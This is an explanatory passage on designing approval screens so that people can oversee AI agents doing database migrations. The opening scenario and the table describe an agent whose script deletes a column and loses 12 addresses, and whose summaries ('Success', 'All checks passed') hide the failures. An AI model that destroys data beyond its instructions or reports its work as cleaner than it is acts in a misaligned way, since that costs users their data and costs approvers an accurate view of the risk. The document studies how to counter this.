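Suppose a user asks an agent to move customers' addresses into a new table without losing any. The agent's script copies the addresses and then deletes the old column. Twelve badly formed addresses fail to copy, and the billing job still reads the old column. The dry run reveals the failed copies but not the billing job's dependence on the old column.

| Poor screen | Better screen | What the change should improve |
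|---|---|---|
| No question | Before the result: "You asked to move all addresses without losing any. Should this change delete anything?" | $r$, and $q$ if the answer contradicts the result |
| "Success" | "Deletes the old address column. 12 of 48,210 addresses are missing from the new table. Show them." | $q$ |
| "All checks passed" | "Passed on the third attempt. Show the two failures." | The approver's estimate of the risk |
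| No mention of gaps | "Not tested: the billing job, which read this column yesterday." | $r$ |
| "Tested on a copy of production" | "Tested on last night's copy, with no other users connected." | $r$ |
| "Apply to production?" | "Apply this exact script. You will be asked again if the script, the table structure or the number of missing addresses changes." | $s$, by catching changes after the dry run |
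| "Yes" or "No" | "Apply", "Copy the addresses but keep the old column" or "Refuse" | The damage if the approver is wrong |

The line about the 12 missing addresses has the best support, because the maze experiments showed that people reject an error more often when it is easy to see. The opening question has weaker support. Only the line about the billing job points to the harm the dry run missed, but nobody has tested a line like it. That line also requires a record of which programs read which columns, and many companies may not have one. Software outside the agent should write the factual lines, so that they don't repeat the agent's mistakes.

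The better screen takes longer to read, as did the fuller screens in Hossain and colleagues' study. Microsoft advises designers to interrupt people only when the consequences are severe, and to use less intrusive signals otherwise. A team could show the full screen for migrations that delete data and a single line for those that only add a column.

Keeping the old column helps even if the approver misses the warning about billing. The billing job can keep reading the old addresses while the team finds out what still depends on them. The old column also still holds the 12 missing addresses, and the team can delete it later, after a separate approval.
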